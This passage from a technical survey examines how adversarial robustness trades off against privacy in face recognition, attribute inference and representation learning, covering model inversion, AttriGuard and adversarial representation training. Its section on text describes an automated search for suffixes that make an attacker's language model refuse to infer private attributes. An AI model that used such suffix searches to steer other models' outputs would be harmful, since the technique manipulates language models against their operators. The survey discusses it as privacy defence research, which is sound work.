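A small β gives a large estimated loss of robust accuracy per point of privacy, so a large estimate can simply mean that robust accuracy at that budget hardly predicts leakage. This probably happened at 0.0005, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 58.3 and the slope in the linear version is indistinguishable from zero. A defender should not expect to lose 5.4 points of robust accuracy for every point of privacy.

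### Anti Adversarial Training

A correlation across 18 models cannot show that fragile features cause the privacy. To test this, Torp and colleagues designed Anti Adversarial Training, which deliberately makes a model rely on fragile features. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a photograph x of person y, and choose another person y′ at random.
2. Use PGD to find a tiny change δ that makes the current model see y′, by lowering the loss for y′ instead of raising the loss for y.
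3. Compute the usual loss on the unaltered photograph with the label y.
4. Compute the loss on the altered photograph with the label y′.
5. Add the second loss to the first with a weight λ, and update the model.

The full objective is

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y′) ]

The altered photograph still looks like person y, so only the invisible change connects it to y′, and the model lowers its loss by relying on such changes. This resembles the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues labelled a slightly altered image of a frog "ship", except that the trainer makes new alterations at every step. The first loss is still needed because fragile features alone did not give competitive accuracy on faces. For the FaceScrub network, ε was 0.00015, PGD ran for three rounds and λ was 0.04.

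The causal test used ten networks, half of them randomly assigned to λ = 0, which is ordinary training. Leakage averaged 84% in that half and 6.5% in the others. The network used for the main comparisons kept a clean accuracy of 93.9%, but changes of at most 0.00001 per pixel cut its accuracy to 11.9%.

Because assignment was random, the extra loss term clearly caused the drop in leakage. It is less certain that the term worked by removing visible features, since it also alters the gradients that the attack follows, and that alone may have made the attack less effective. The amount of protection also varied a lot. For a smaller network trained on CelebA, IF-GMI leakage was 91.3% without a defence and 61.7% or 78.3% with Anti Adversarial Training, depending on its settings. In a check on photographs of 120 dog breeds, PPA leakage fell from 82.0% to 38.6%.

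### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Smith, Torp and Breuer later tested the regression on a wider set of models in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026). They compared 13 training conditions: nine defences, no defence, adversarial training at two budgets, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two photographs. They applied the published coefficients to 32 models from eight conditions that the original regression had left out. The pseudo-R² dropped to 0.317, with a typical error of 34 percentage points.

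Adversarially trained models leaked far less than the regression predicted. Two defences also seemed to provide privacy with almost no drawback: NegLS, which makes the model overconfident, and MIDRE, which trains on photographs with random patches erased. Both leaked much less than an undefended network and were nearly as robust.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the standard attack was failing for reasons unrelated to privacy. They raised its learning rate tenfold, so that it would be less likely to get stuck, and replaced its loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or a version adapted from NegLS. Cross-entropy pushes on the target person's score with a gradient of p − 1, where p is the model's confidence that the face shows that person. The push fades as p approaches 1. The adapted version replaces the 1 with

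q = 1.05 − 0.05 / C

where C is the number of people. For 530 people q is about 1.0499, so the gradient is still about −0.05 when the model is completely confident, and the attack can go on improving the face.

They also questioned the classifier that scores the reconstructions, because one that relies on fragile features might miss a likeness that a person would see, or recognise someone from patterns invisible to people. They rescored the same images with an adversarially trained classifier. The table shows results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, where "adapted" means whichever of the standard attack and its two variants was most successful.

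| Training | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 | Leakage, standard attack | Leakage, adapted attack | Leakage, standard attack, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| TL-DMI | 0.0% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| NegLS | 78.4% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| MIDRE | 85.0% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Trap-MID | 0.0% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Anti Adversarial Training | 0.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
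| Adversarial training (ε = 0.031) | 87.7% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

NegLS appeared private on FaceScrub mostly because the attack had stalled. This result held only partly on CelebA, where the adapted attacks raised leakage with NegLS from 34.0% to just 35.9%. On FaceScrub, the adapted attacks did no better than the original ones against Anti Adversarial Training, which makes it more likely that this method really removes visible structure.

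The choice of classifier mattered even more for the adversarially trained model. On the same images, its leakage was 43.0% by the standard classifier and 90.1% by the robust one. The undefended model's fell from 82.3% to 46.3%, so which model appears to expose people more depends on the classifier. The robust classifier may give adversarially trained models higher leakage scores because it was trained the same way, and Smith and colleagues do not treat either score as the truth. They also report the distance between the reconstructions and the real photographs, measured with FaceNet, a separate face recognition network. The undefended model's reconstructions were slightly closer, at 0.81 against 0.85, which does not support the robust classifier's result that the adversarially trained model leaks about twice as much.

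To see whether better measurement restored the relation, Smith and colleagues refitted the regression on 16 models from the original conditions and used it to predict the other 32:

| Measurement of leakage | Pseudo-R² on the other 32 models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack and classifier | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Adapted attack | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Robust classifier | 0.701 | 16 points |
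| Both changes | 0.740 | 16 points |

Refitting alone raised the figure from 0.317 to 0.598, so the new attacks and classifier account for only part of the rise to 0.740. Refitting also changed the coefficient for the smallest budget from positive to negative. Robust models do tend to leak more, but the regression does not give a stable estimate of how much leakage increases with robustness.

Some models also depart from the pattern. Trap-MID plants a hidden trigger in the network to mislead the attack. It left the model extremely fragile, yet the adapted attack still reached 87.3%, so fragility does not guarantee privacy. MIDRE may be an exception in the other direction. Its robust accuracy stayed within two points of the undefended network's at all three budgets, and it leaked 26.5 points less under the adapted attack, though a better attack might close that gap. Smith and colleagues leave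 open whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off.

Adversarially trained models may leak more because of their gradients. The attack can only make changes to a face that its generator can produce, so it works better when the model's gradients point towards visible changes. In adversarially trained models, the gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth. But when the match between the gradients and the generator's possible changes was measured directly, it predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 models. The explanation is plausible, but this test gives it little support.

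### From reconstructed faces to private attributes

The mechanism is the part most likely to carry over to attribute inference. A defence can hide visible traits by making the model rely on fragile features, which makes the model easier to fool. The attack by Struppek and colleagues compares a recogniser's scores for male and female versions of a face. Because gender is a visible trait, this attack should work less well on a model trained with Anti Adversarial Training, but neither of the two papers on the trade-off tests this.

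The same defence might do nothing against an attacker who has the representation and does not need to see a face to infer gender. Fragile features can carry information about gender as well as identity, so a failed reconstruction is not evidence that the representation hides gender.

A privacy defence may also weaken robustness much less when it has to hide only one attribute. Almost any visible detail helps to reconstruct a face, so an inversion defence has to suppress visible structure in general. But if a network detects smiles and the defender wants to hide gender, the network can keep using the shape of the mouth, which is hard to disguise with small pixel changes, and ignore the hair and jawline. It loses robustness only to the extent that the robust evidence for a smile also reveals gender.

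Results for differential privacy are also too mixed to support a general rule. Torp and colleagues cite work by Tursynbek and colleagues and by Boenisch and colleagues in which aspects of differentially private training made models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, but they also cite Zhang and Bu, who found that differentially private models can be robust.

The attackers differ too. In both papers on the trade-off, the attacker has the model's weights and targets classes from the training set, which are nearly always the people a face recogniser identifies. An attacker who receives only a representation cannot run these attacks.

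## Adversarial examples as a protection for attributes

Robustness and privacy also conflict when the privacy defence is an adversarial example. An attacker who infers private attributes with a classifier relies on a model that small input changes can fool, so people can protect themselves by altering what they publish. The usual roles are reversed, since the user makes the perturbation and the privacy attacker owns the model. Any method that makes classifiers harder to fool then helps the attacker.

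Two papers on images used adversarial examples for privacy before *AttriGuard* (2018), which Jia and Gong call the first work to do so. *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (2017) treated the contest between a user and a recogniser as a game. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017) presented a network that alters a face photograph so that a gender classifier fails on it while a face matcher still works. *AttriGuard* applies the idea to data such as app ratings and page likes, and lets the user limit how much of the data changes.

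### How AttriGuard works

In the main experiment, a user has rated apps on Google Play, and the private attribute is the user's city. The attacker trains a classifier on people who disclose both their ratings and their city. AttriGuard would run on the user's side, for example as a browser extension. It has no access to the attacker's classifier, so it uses its own, C, and relies on transferability, meaning that a change that fools one classifier often fools another trained for the same task. It doesn't know the user's true city either, because a defender who stored everyone's private attributes would be a target for theft.

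In the first phase, AttriGuard looks for the smallest change rᵢ that makes C predict city i, and does this for every city:

minimise ‖rᵢ‖₀ subject to C(x + rᵢ) = i

Here ‖rᵢ‖₀ is the number of ratings that change. The ratings are on a scale from 0 (not rated) to 1 (five stars). For each city, the search goes as follows:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible change to a rating would raise C's score for city i, allowing for how far that rating can still move.
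2. Make the most useful change, which means either setting a rating to five stars or deleting it.
3. Stop if C now predicts city i. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Users can restrict the search to apps they have already rated or to apps they haven't, but it works best when it covers both.

The second phase picks one of these changes at random. The defender chooses a target distribution p for the attacker's guesses, such as each city's share of the population. AttriGuard then finds probabilities Mᵢ as close to p as possible, while keeping the average number of changed ratings within a limit β:

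minimise Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / Mᵢ) subject to Σ Mᵢ‖rᵢ‖₀ ≤ β

When the limit matters, the solution is

Mᵢ = pᵢ / (μ‖rᵢ‖₀ + λ)

where the constants μ and λ make the probabilities add up to 1 and use up the limit exactly. Cities that require more changes therefore get a lower probability than their target. Suppose there are three cities with equal targets, and that moving the prediction to them takes 0, 2 and 6 changes. Choosing them equally often would take 2.67 changes on average. With a limit of 2, the probabilities become 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

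The random choice also helps against an attacker who knows about the defence. If a protection always turned "female" into "male" and the reverse, the attacker could undo it by swapping the answers. With a generous limit, AttriGuard draws C's prediction from p whatever the user's city is, so that prediction reveals nothing about the city. But a different classifier might still learn the city from the user's other ratings.

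### Tests against robust classifiers

Jia and Gong tested this defence on 16,238 users from 25 cities, who had each rated an average of 23.2 apps out of 10,000. They used 90% of the users for training and attacked the rest. Without a defence, a neural network guessed a user's city correctly 39% of the time, logistic regression 43% and a random forest 44%. Always guessing the most common city was right 10% of the time. Changing at most four ratings per user on average cut the accuracy of several attacks by about 75%, to roughly that level.

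Three of the attackers used classifiers meant to resist adversarial examples:

- **Adversarial training.** The attacker applied AttriGuard to the training users' ratings and trained the network on the result. It did almost exactly as well as the ordinary network, so the extra training gained nothing.
- **Defensive distillation.** The attacker retrained the network on softened labels. This was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network under the defence.
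- **Region-based classification.** The attacker took a majority vote over 100 random points near the user's ratings. AttriGuard remained effective against this too.

A fourth attacker tried to remove the changes. It rebuilt the table of ratings from 500 underlying factors, which tends to smooth out ratings that don't fit a user's general pattern. Its accuracy fell more slowly than any other attacker's as the limit rose, and once the limit exceeded three changes, only the random forest was more accurate. But the smoothing also removes real information, and the attack was only 27% accurate to begin with.

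These tests don't show that AttriGuard would withstand a truly robust attacker. The adversarial training, as described, altered the training data in advance, whereas Mądry and colleagues generate adversarial examples against the current weights at every training step. Jia and Gong say adversarial training failed because it does not resist attacks with many steps, but the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues resist such attacks to a considerable extent.

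Jia and Gong (2019), in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, expect an arms race in which attackers could use more robust classifiers as these appear, or find better ways to detect the changes made to the data. They speculate that a large enough change will fool any robust classifier, so the defence would still work but would reduce the data's usefulness more. They also call transferability the key to this kind of defence, and suggest improving it with larger changes or by fooling several classifiers at once.

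In the AttriGuard experiments, changes made to fool the defender's classifier also worked well against the attacker's. With a limit of four, the attacker's accuracy was about 10% when attacker and defender trained on the same people, and below 15% when they had no training data in common. Protection was better when both used neural networks than when the defender used logistic regression against a neural network. Images may be harder to protect this way. Li and Shamsabadi (2020), in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection*, note that perturbations often fail on other classifiers because they overfit to the ones they were made for. *InfoScrub* (2020) found the same weakness in two earlier methods for editing attributes out of photographs.

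### Protecting text from language models

Attribute inference from text no longer requires a specially trained classifier. An attacker can give someone's online comments to a language model and ask it to guess the writer's age, income or city. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences against this: TRACE, which removes information from the text, and RPS, which fools the model.

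TRACE masks the cues in a text that let a language model infer an attribute of its writer. One language model's attention weights indicate which words matter most for the inference, and another model explains step by step how it would guess the attribute. A model then rewrites the text to break that reasoning, and the process repeats up to five times. In one example, a film fan's description of himself as "a bloke in Montreal" became "a person in a city", and the model's guess about his gender changed from male to female. The rewrite also removed the mention of Bond films, which were the subject of the comment.

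RPS keeps the user's words unchanged and adds a short suffix that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. An automated search tries many suffixes and keeps those that make a refusal more likely. The search needs the model's token probabilities, so Yan and colleagues used it only on open models. The table shows inference accuracy on synthetic comments, with GPT-4o used for masking. Each suffix was tuned on the same model the attacker used.

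| Attacker's model | No defence | Masking | Suffix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 49.7% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.6% | 25.1% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | – | – |

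The figures near zero overstate the privacy because they count every refusal as a wrong answer, although an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess. When Yan and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess, the attacker's accuracy against the combined defence was 13% to 14% on the four open models. On Llama 2 13B, masking reduced accuracy for gender from 79.3% to 52.8%, which is close to chance, while the suffix reduced it to zero. The zero doesn't represent more privacy than chance, because an attacker who is refused can still guess gender at random and be right about half the time.

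Masking reduces text quality more than adding a suffix does. A language model rated the rewritten text for meaning, readability and invented details, scoring it 86.7% when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 80.8% when GPT-3.5 Turbo did. An earlier anonymiser by Staab and colleagues scored 88.3% and 91.7% with the same two models. Text with a suffix scored about 98%, but on a different measure, similarity in meaning to the original, which doesn't show whether readers would mind a strange string of words at the end of a comment.

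Masking at least halved accuracy on all seven models, even though GPT-4o did all the rewriting. The evidence for the suffix is narrower. A suffix tuned jointly on the three Llama models in the table reduced accuracy on two Llama 3.2 models outside the tuning set, from 33.1% to 6.9% on one and from 54.1% to zero on the other, but these are close relatives of the models used for tuning. Yan and colleagues report no suffix results for GPT-4o or Gemini. Qwen2.5 tends to answer anyway, so they had to switch to a suffix that pushes it towards a wrong answer.

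They also tested the suffix, without masking, against attackers who tried to remove it. Cutting up to 64 characters from the end of the text raised the attackers' accuracy from 1.7% to 27.4% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 0% to 0.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. Having GPT-4o delete anything that looked odd raised it to 23.6% and 33.9%, respectively. These figures are well below those with no defence, but an attacker who removes the whole suffix recovers the original text and all its cues.

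### When a robust attacker wins

The earlier example with two features also shows what a robust attacker can and can't recover. Suppose each person publishes both features in the version where x₁ = y, x₂ = 0.1u, and y matches u for 80% of people. An ordinary attacker would read u from the sign of x₂ and always be right. A robust attacker would use the sign of x₁, which small changes can't reverse. The table shows how often each attacker is right after the user makes different changes.

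| User's change | Largest change to a number | Attacker reads x₂ | Attacker reads x₂ and swaps the answer | Attacker reads x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Reverse the sign of x₂ | 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Set x₂ to 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Set both numbers to 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reversing x₂ fools the ordinary attacker completely but removes no information. Setting x₂ to zero is a smaller change and erases what x₂ revealed, so no attacker can recover it. The robust attacker is still 80% accurate because the user has not changed x₁. If x₂ were the only cue, setting it to zero would defeat even a robust attacker. A robust attacker therefore succeeds only if robust evidence of the attribute remains, and the user can remove that evidence only with a large change.

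Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images*, studied an attacker who re-identifies people through attribute inference. The attacker predicts sex and hair, eye and skin colour from a photograph of a face, then looks for a matching genome in a public database. Against ordinary classifiers, changing each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought the rate of successful matches close to zero. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the same change left the success rate above chance, at up to about 20%. Raising the limit to 0.025 brought it close to zero, but people can see changes of that size.

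Robust training also made the attacker less accurate on unaltered photographs, and training at budgets above 0.01 reduced matching on them to chance. In a supplement, Venkatesaramani and colleagues report that robust training made predictions of sex and skin colour more resistant, but either didn't help predictions of hair and eye colour or made them slightly worse. They suspect a shortage of training data, and the main test of robust attackers used only 77 people for training and 49 for testing.

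A study of authorship attribution, a related privacy attack, suggests that a defense that fools a classifier is easier to undo than one that removes information. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tried to identify which of 15 bloggers had written a post. Their classifier named the right blogger for 76.7% of the original posts. They then disguised the posts with two programs. Mutant-X repeatedly changes the text to lower a classifier's confidence in the true author, while DS-PAN simplifies sentences using fixed rules.

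| Program | Attacker trained on original posts | Attacker trained on posts disguised by both programs | Attacker trained on posts disguised by the same program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant-X | 44.3% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| DS-PAN | 50.7% | 63.9% | 68.6% |

Retraining on the right program recovered 97% of the accuracy lost to Mutant-X but only 69% of that lost to DS-PAN. Simplification probably removes some of a writer's style permanently. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Mutant-X, though, because the attacker had the same training documents and used the same type of classifier that it was designed to fool.

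The attacker can also wait for better models. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about tools that alter photographs to spoil the training of face recognisers. A user alters a picture once, before posting it, and it has to fool every later model, including models trained on the output of the same tool. The argument applies equally to altered ratings and to comments with a suffix, which an attacker can save now and try again with a better model. The models in the TRACE-RPS tests are already well behind the strongest ones available.

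Similar problems arise when the owner of a model alters representations instead of photographs. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) attacks methods meant to hide attributes such as gender in face representations. It compares a protected representation with a small labelled collection processed by the same method, and infers the attribute from the closest matches. Faces with similar representations usually share attributes, and a representation that still identifies people has to preserve much of that similarity.

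## Training a representation to hide an attribute

The owner of a face encoder can train it to leave gender out of its representations, instead of altering them afterwards. The usual method trains the encoder f alongside two classifiers. A task classifier h predicts the label y from the representation z, and an attribute classifier g predicts the private attribute u from the same z. Training changes f so that h predicts accurately and g does not.

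Papers call this kind of training adversarial representation learning, or just adversarial training. The "adversary" is the attribute classifier, and the training doesn't alter any inputs. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Neural Representations of Text*, by Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, similarly uses "adversarial attacks" to mean inferring a writer's attributes or reconstructing the text from its representation.

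### One round of the game

Cross-entropy (CE) measures how badly each classifier does. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true answer. With a weight λ on privacy, the objective, as Zhao, Chi and colleagues write it in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, is

min over f and h, max over g, of CE(y; h(z)) − λ · CE(u; g(z))

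A round of updates can go like this:

1. Take a batch of photographs with known labels and attributes, and compute their representations.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and update g to lower its own cross-entropy, so that it gets better at reading the attribute.
3. Hold g fixed and update the encoder to lower the whole objective. The gradient passes back through g, so it indicates which changes to z would mislead g most.
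4. Update h to lower its cross-entropy on the new representations.

Suppose λ is 1, the task loss is 0.30 and the attribute loss is 0.40, so the objective is −0.10. An encoder update that raises these losses to 0.35 and 0.60 lowers the objective to −0.25, so it counts as progress even though it makes the task classifier slightly worse.

Without the task loss, the encoder could defeat g by producing the same vector for every photograph. *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training* (Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti, 2018) replaces the task loss with a rule that needs no task label, requiring every number in z to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the photographs. This keeps the representations varied but doesn't control what information they retain. In one test, the encoder had to hide whether a photograph showed an army base. With this rule alone, new classifiers recognised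 army bases 75.4% of the time and airport terminals 76.1%. When the encoder also had to preserve whether a photograph showed an airport terminal, they recognised army bases 65.3% of the time and airport terminals 91.6%.

### Different ways to make the classifier fail

Maximising the attribute classifier's loss doesn't necessarily leave it uncertain. If g is confidently wrong about everyone's gender, its loss is very high, but anyone who swaps its answers is always right. Pittaluga and colleagues therefore train the encoder towards the opposite of whatever g currently predicts, which lowers g's confidence whether it is right or wrong. With the more common update, which trains the encoder towards the wrong label, g detected army bases only 51.1% of the time while training against the encoder, but a classifier trained afterwards reached 83.9%. With the changed update, the later classifier reached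 64.2%.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, push g's output towards the uniform distribution, which gives every value of the attribute the same probability. In their example, the attribute has three possible values and the first is true. The predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same loss, because both give the true value a probability of 0.33, but only the uniform one gives an observer no information about the attribute. Updating the encoder also no longer requires private labels, although updating g does, so the encoder can learn from photographs of people who never disclosed the attribute.

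If g were perfect, the encoder would maximise the conditional entropy H(u | z) in both versions. The two versions differ because g is imperfect and keeps changing. In a toy game with one weight per network, Roy and Boddeti found that the maximum-loss version could circle the solution without reaching it, while the uniform version converged. They also proved that the best encoder makes g's output uniform when the label and the attribute are independent. This can hold only if all values of the attribute are equally common, because a perfect classifier's predictions average to the true frequencies.

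A uniform output is also a crude target for an attribute with many values, such as identity. The encoder might make a person hard to distinguish from people who look very different, but not from those who look similar. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) addresses this with "focal entropy", which encourages uniform predictions separately among the most similar people and among everyone else.

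### DPFE and DeepObfuscator

The Deep Private-Feature Extractor (DPFE) needs no attribute classifier. Osia, Taheri and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Private-Feature Extraction*, start from the aim of keeping I(y; z) high and I(u; z) low. To estimate the second quantity, they place a small Gaussian bump around each training representation and treat each group's distribution as a mixture of these bumps. This gives an approximate upper bound:

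I(u; z) ≤ (1 / σN²) · Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², summed over pairs with uᵢ ≠ uⱼ

Here N is the number of training examples and σ is the variance of the bumps. Training minimises the task loss plus a multiple of this sum, which pulls together the representations of people with different attributes. Each coordinate of z must have variance 1, so the encoder cannot shrink all the representations towards a single point. Osia and colleagues used the method to hide identity while preserving attributes such as gender and age. They added noise to z after training for more privacy.

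For an attribute with two equally common values, the variance rule makes this penalty very weak. If z has d coordinates and the two groups' average representations are μ₀ and μ₁, the average squared distance between people from different groups is

2d + ½ ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

The penalty therefore reaches its minimum when the two averages are equal, even if the groups still differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues, who used DPFE to hide gender, attribute its weak results to the assumption that representations are Gaussian. But DPFE assumes only that the bumps are Gaussian, and it may matter more that the penalty depends only on the averages.

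DeepObfuscator, from Li, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *DeepObfuscator*, is meant for a phone that computes z and sends it to a cloud service. It plays the maximum-loss game and adds another opponent, a network that tries to reconstruct the photograph from z. Let S(a, b) be a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two pictures look. Training alternates between two losses for the encoder:

CE(y; h(z)) − λ₁ · CE(u; g(z))

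CE(y; h(z)) + λ₂ · [ S(original, reconstruction) − S(noise, reconstruction) ]

The second loss makes reconstructions look less like the original and more like random noise. A full round takes four batches: one to update the encoder against the reconstructor, one to update it against g, one to update the reconstructor and g, and one to update the task classifier.

In a smile-detection test, accuracy at inferring gender fell from 97.4% to 58.9%, and the reconstructions' similarity to the originals fell from 0.95 to 0.32. Smile-detection accuracy fell by about two percentage points. When Li and colleagues trained only against g, faces remained recognisable in the reconstructions. When they trained only against the reconstructor, people could not recognise the faces, but a classifier still identified the correct gender in 93.7% of the reconstructions.

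The methods need different labels for training:

| Method | Task label | Private attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum loss | yes | yes |
| Uniform output | yes | only to update g |
| Changed update with variance rule | no | only to update g |
| DPFE | yes | yes |
| DeepObfuscator | yes | yes |

The joint defence by Zhang and colleagues uses the maximum-loss game for privacy, but it does not need a task label because another term preserves general information about the photograph.

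### When a failing classifier is misleading

The game measures privacy by how badly g does, and g may do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with privacy. For any attribute classifier,

CE(u; g(z)) = H(u | z) + E[ KL( P(u | z) ‖ g(z) ) ]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far g's predictions are from the true probabilities. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never below H(u | z). This gives the lower bound on I(u; z) that Öztürk and colleagues prove. However, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that a privacy guarantee needs an upper bound.

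An encoder can raise the cross-entropy by removing information about u, which raises H(u | z), or by storing it in a form that g predicts from poorly, which raises the divergence. Both count equally towards the encoder's objective, but only removing the information protects u. For an evenly split binary attribute, H(u | z) cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so any loss above that must come from errors in g's predictions. If g assigns a probability of 1% to the correct value for every person, its loss is 4.6 nats, even though z may reveal u completely. *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) also notes that maximising cross-entropy makes the loss unbounded.

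A weak classifier can miss an attribute completely. For example, suppose z has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The attribute u is 1 if the coordinates are equal and 0 if they differ, a pattern known as XOR.

| z₁ | z₂ | u | Linear classifier's probability that u = 1 | Answer "1" if z₁ + z₂ > 1 | Answer "1" if z₁ · z₂ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
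| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy (logistic regression) can do no better than predict 50% for everyone. Its loss is 0.69 nats, which suggests that z contains no information about u. But the product of the coordinates determines u, so H(u | z) is zero. Even a linear classifier gets three of the four cases right if the attacker chooses it for accuracy instead of cross-entropy. DPFE's penalty would also miss the pattern, since both groups average (0, 0) and each coordinate has variance 1.

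A deeper attribute classifier would learn XOR easily, but neural networks fail in similar ways. Gupta and colleagues tested representations from two methods of this kind, including the one by Roy and Boddeti. Classifiers trained directly on z could not predict the attribute. After standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, classifiers no more complex than the one the encoder had trained against predicted it easily. Scaling adds no information about any individual, so z must already have contained the attribute. *Unsupervised Robust Disentangling of Latent Characteristics for Image Synthesis* (2019) describes the same problem in another setting, where the encoder defeated the classifier it trained against but a separately trained classifier could still recover the information.

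A stronger attribute classifier narrows the gap. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) shows that its version of the game gives a true upper bound as the classifier approaches the best possible one. But most methods update the classifier for only one or a few steps between encoder updates. Zhang and colleagues introduce their privacy term as an upper bound on mutual information, but they train with the classifier's cross-entropy, which has the same weakness.

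Gupta and colleagues avoid the game by using an identity that holds when z depends only on the input x and independent noise:

I(u; z) = I(x; z) − I(x; z | u)

They subtract a lower bound on the second term from an upper bound on the first, which gives an upper bound on the difference without using an attribute classifier. In most of their experiments, however, they double the second term because this works better, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

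### What the game leaves out

None of these losses encourages robustness, because they are all computed on unaltered inputs. An encoder can lower the task loss with either fragile or robust features. Training may even favor fragile features if the robust evidence for the label also reveals the private attribute, because using that evidence raises the privacy penalty.

In the earlier two-feature example with x₁ = u and x₂ = 0.1y, the best encoder for a moderate λ discards x₁ and keeps the fragile x₂, so robust accuracy is 0%. If the two features swap roles, the best encoder discards the fragile feature instead, and robust accuracy is 100%.

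Tampering could also defeat the privacy protection. The attribute classifier never trains on altered photographs, so someone who alters a photograph before the encoder processes it might obtain a representation that reveals gender, even if the original photograph's representation does not.

These arguments are based on the form of the loss, not on measurements. Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the privacy term's effect on robustness in their experiments, because whenever they raised the weight on privacy, they also lowered the weight on robustness.

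## One training objective for robustness, privacy and accuracy

To resist both attacks, an encoder needs a third term in its loss, for robustness, beside the terms for privacy and usefulness. Zhang and colleagues presented such a loss in 2025 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They call the method ARPRL (adversarially robust and privacy-preserving representation learning) and describe it as the first step towards mitigating both attacks. Because the owner may not know what people will use the representations for, ARPRL trains the encoder to preserve information about the input in general, instead of the accuracy of one classifier.

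### Three goals as formulas

Let z′ = f(x′) be the representation of an altered input x′. The encoder f has three goals:

privacy: minimise I(z; u)

usefulness: maximise I(x; z | u)

robustness: maximise the smallest I(x′; z′ | u) over all x′ within ε of x

The vertical bar marks conditional mutual information, which is how much someone who already knows u can learn about x from z. If u is gender, one would measure the mutual information between photographs and representations among women, do the same among men, and average the two results.

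The identity that Gupta and colleagues use, rearranged, shows why this matters:

I(x; z) = I(z; u) + I(x; z | u)

An encoder trained to maximise the left side would increase it by storing gender in z, by at most 0.69 nats for a two-valued attribute. Conditioning on u removes that gain, but only the privacy goal penalises storing details such as hair length, which varies among women and also helps predict gender.

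*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* had already proposed the first two goals in 2018, maximising I(x; z | u) under a limit on I(z; u), and ARPRL adds the third.

### Representation vulnerability

The robustness goal comes from Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*. They define the vulnerability of a representation as the largest loss of information that an attacker can cause:

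RV(f) = max over x′ of [ I(x; z) − I(x′; z′) ]

Mutual information describes a whole population, so this attacker alters every photograph, each by at most ε, to make the representations as uninformative as possible.

ARPRL uses the same definition with both terms conditional on u. Suppose the trainer gives usefulness a weight a and subtracts vulnerability with a weight b. The two copies of I(x; z | u) then combine:

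a · I(x; z | u) − b · RV(f | u) = (a − b) · I(x; z | u) + b · min I(x′; z′ | u)

Zhu and colleagues set a equal to b, so they train only on the worst case. This is why the third goal refers only to altered inputs.

They also prove a limit on what a vulnerable representation can support. If all labels are equally common, no classifier that uses z can have a robust accuracy above

( min I(x′; z′) + log 2 ) / log( number of classes )

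The most robust of their CIFAR-10 networks by this measure kept 1.08 nats in the worst case, which gives a ceiling of 77%. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison reached only about 50%. Worst-case information is therefore necessary for robustness but doesn't guarantee it, because the information that survives an attack may be about a picture's background rather than its label.

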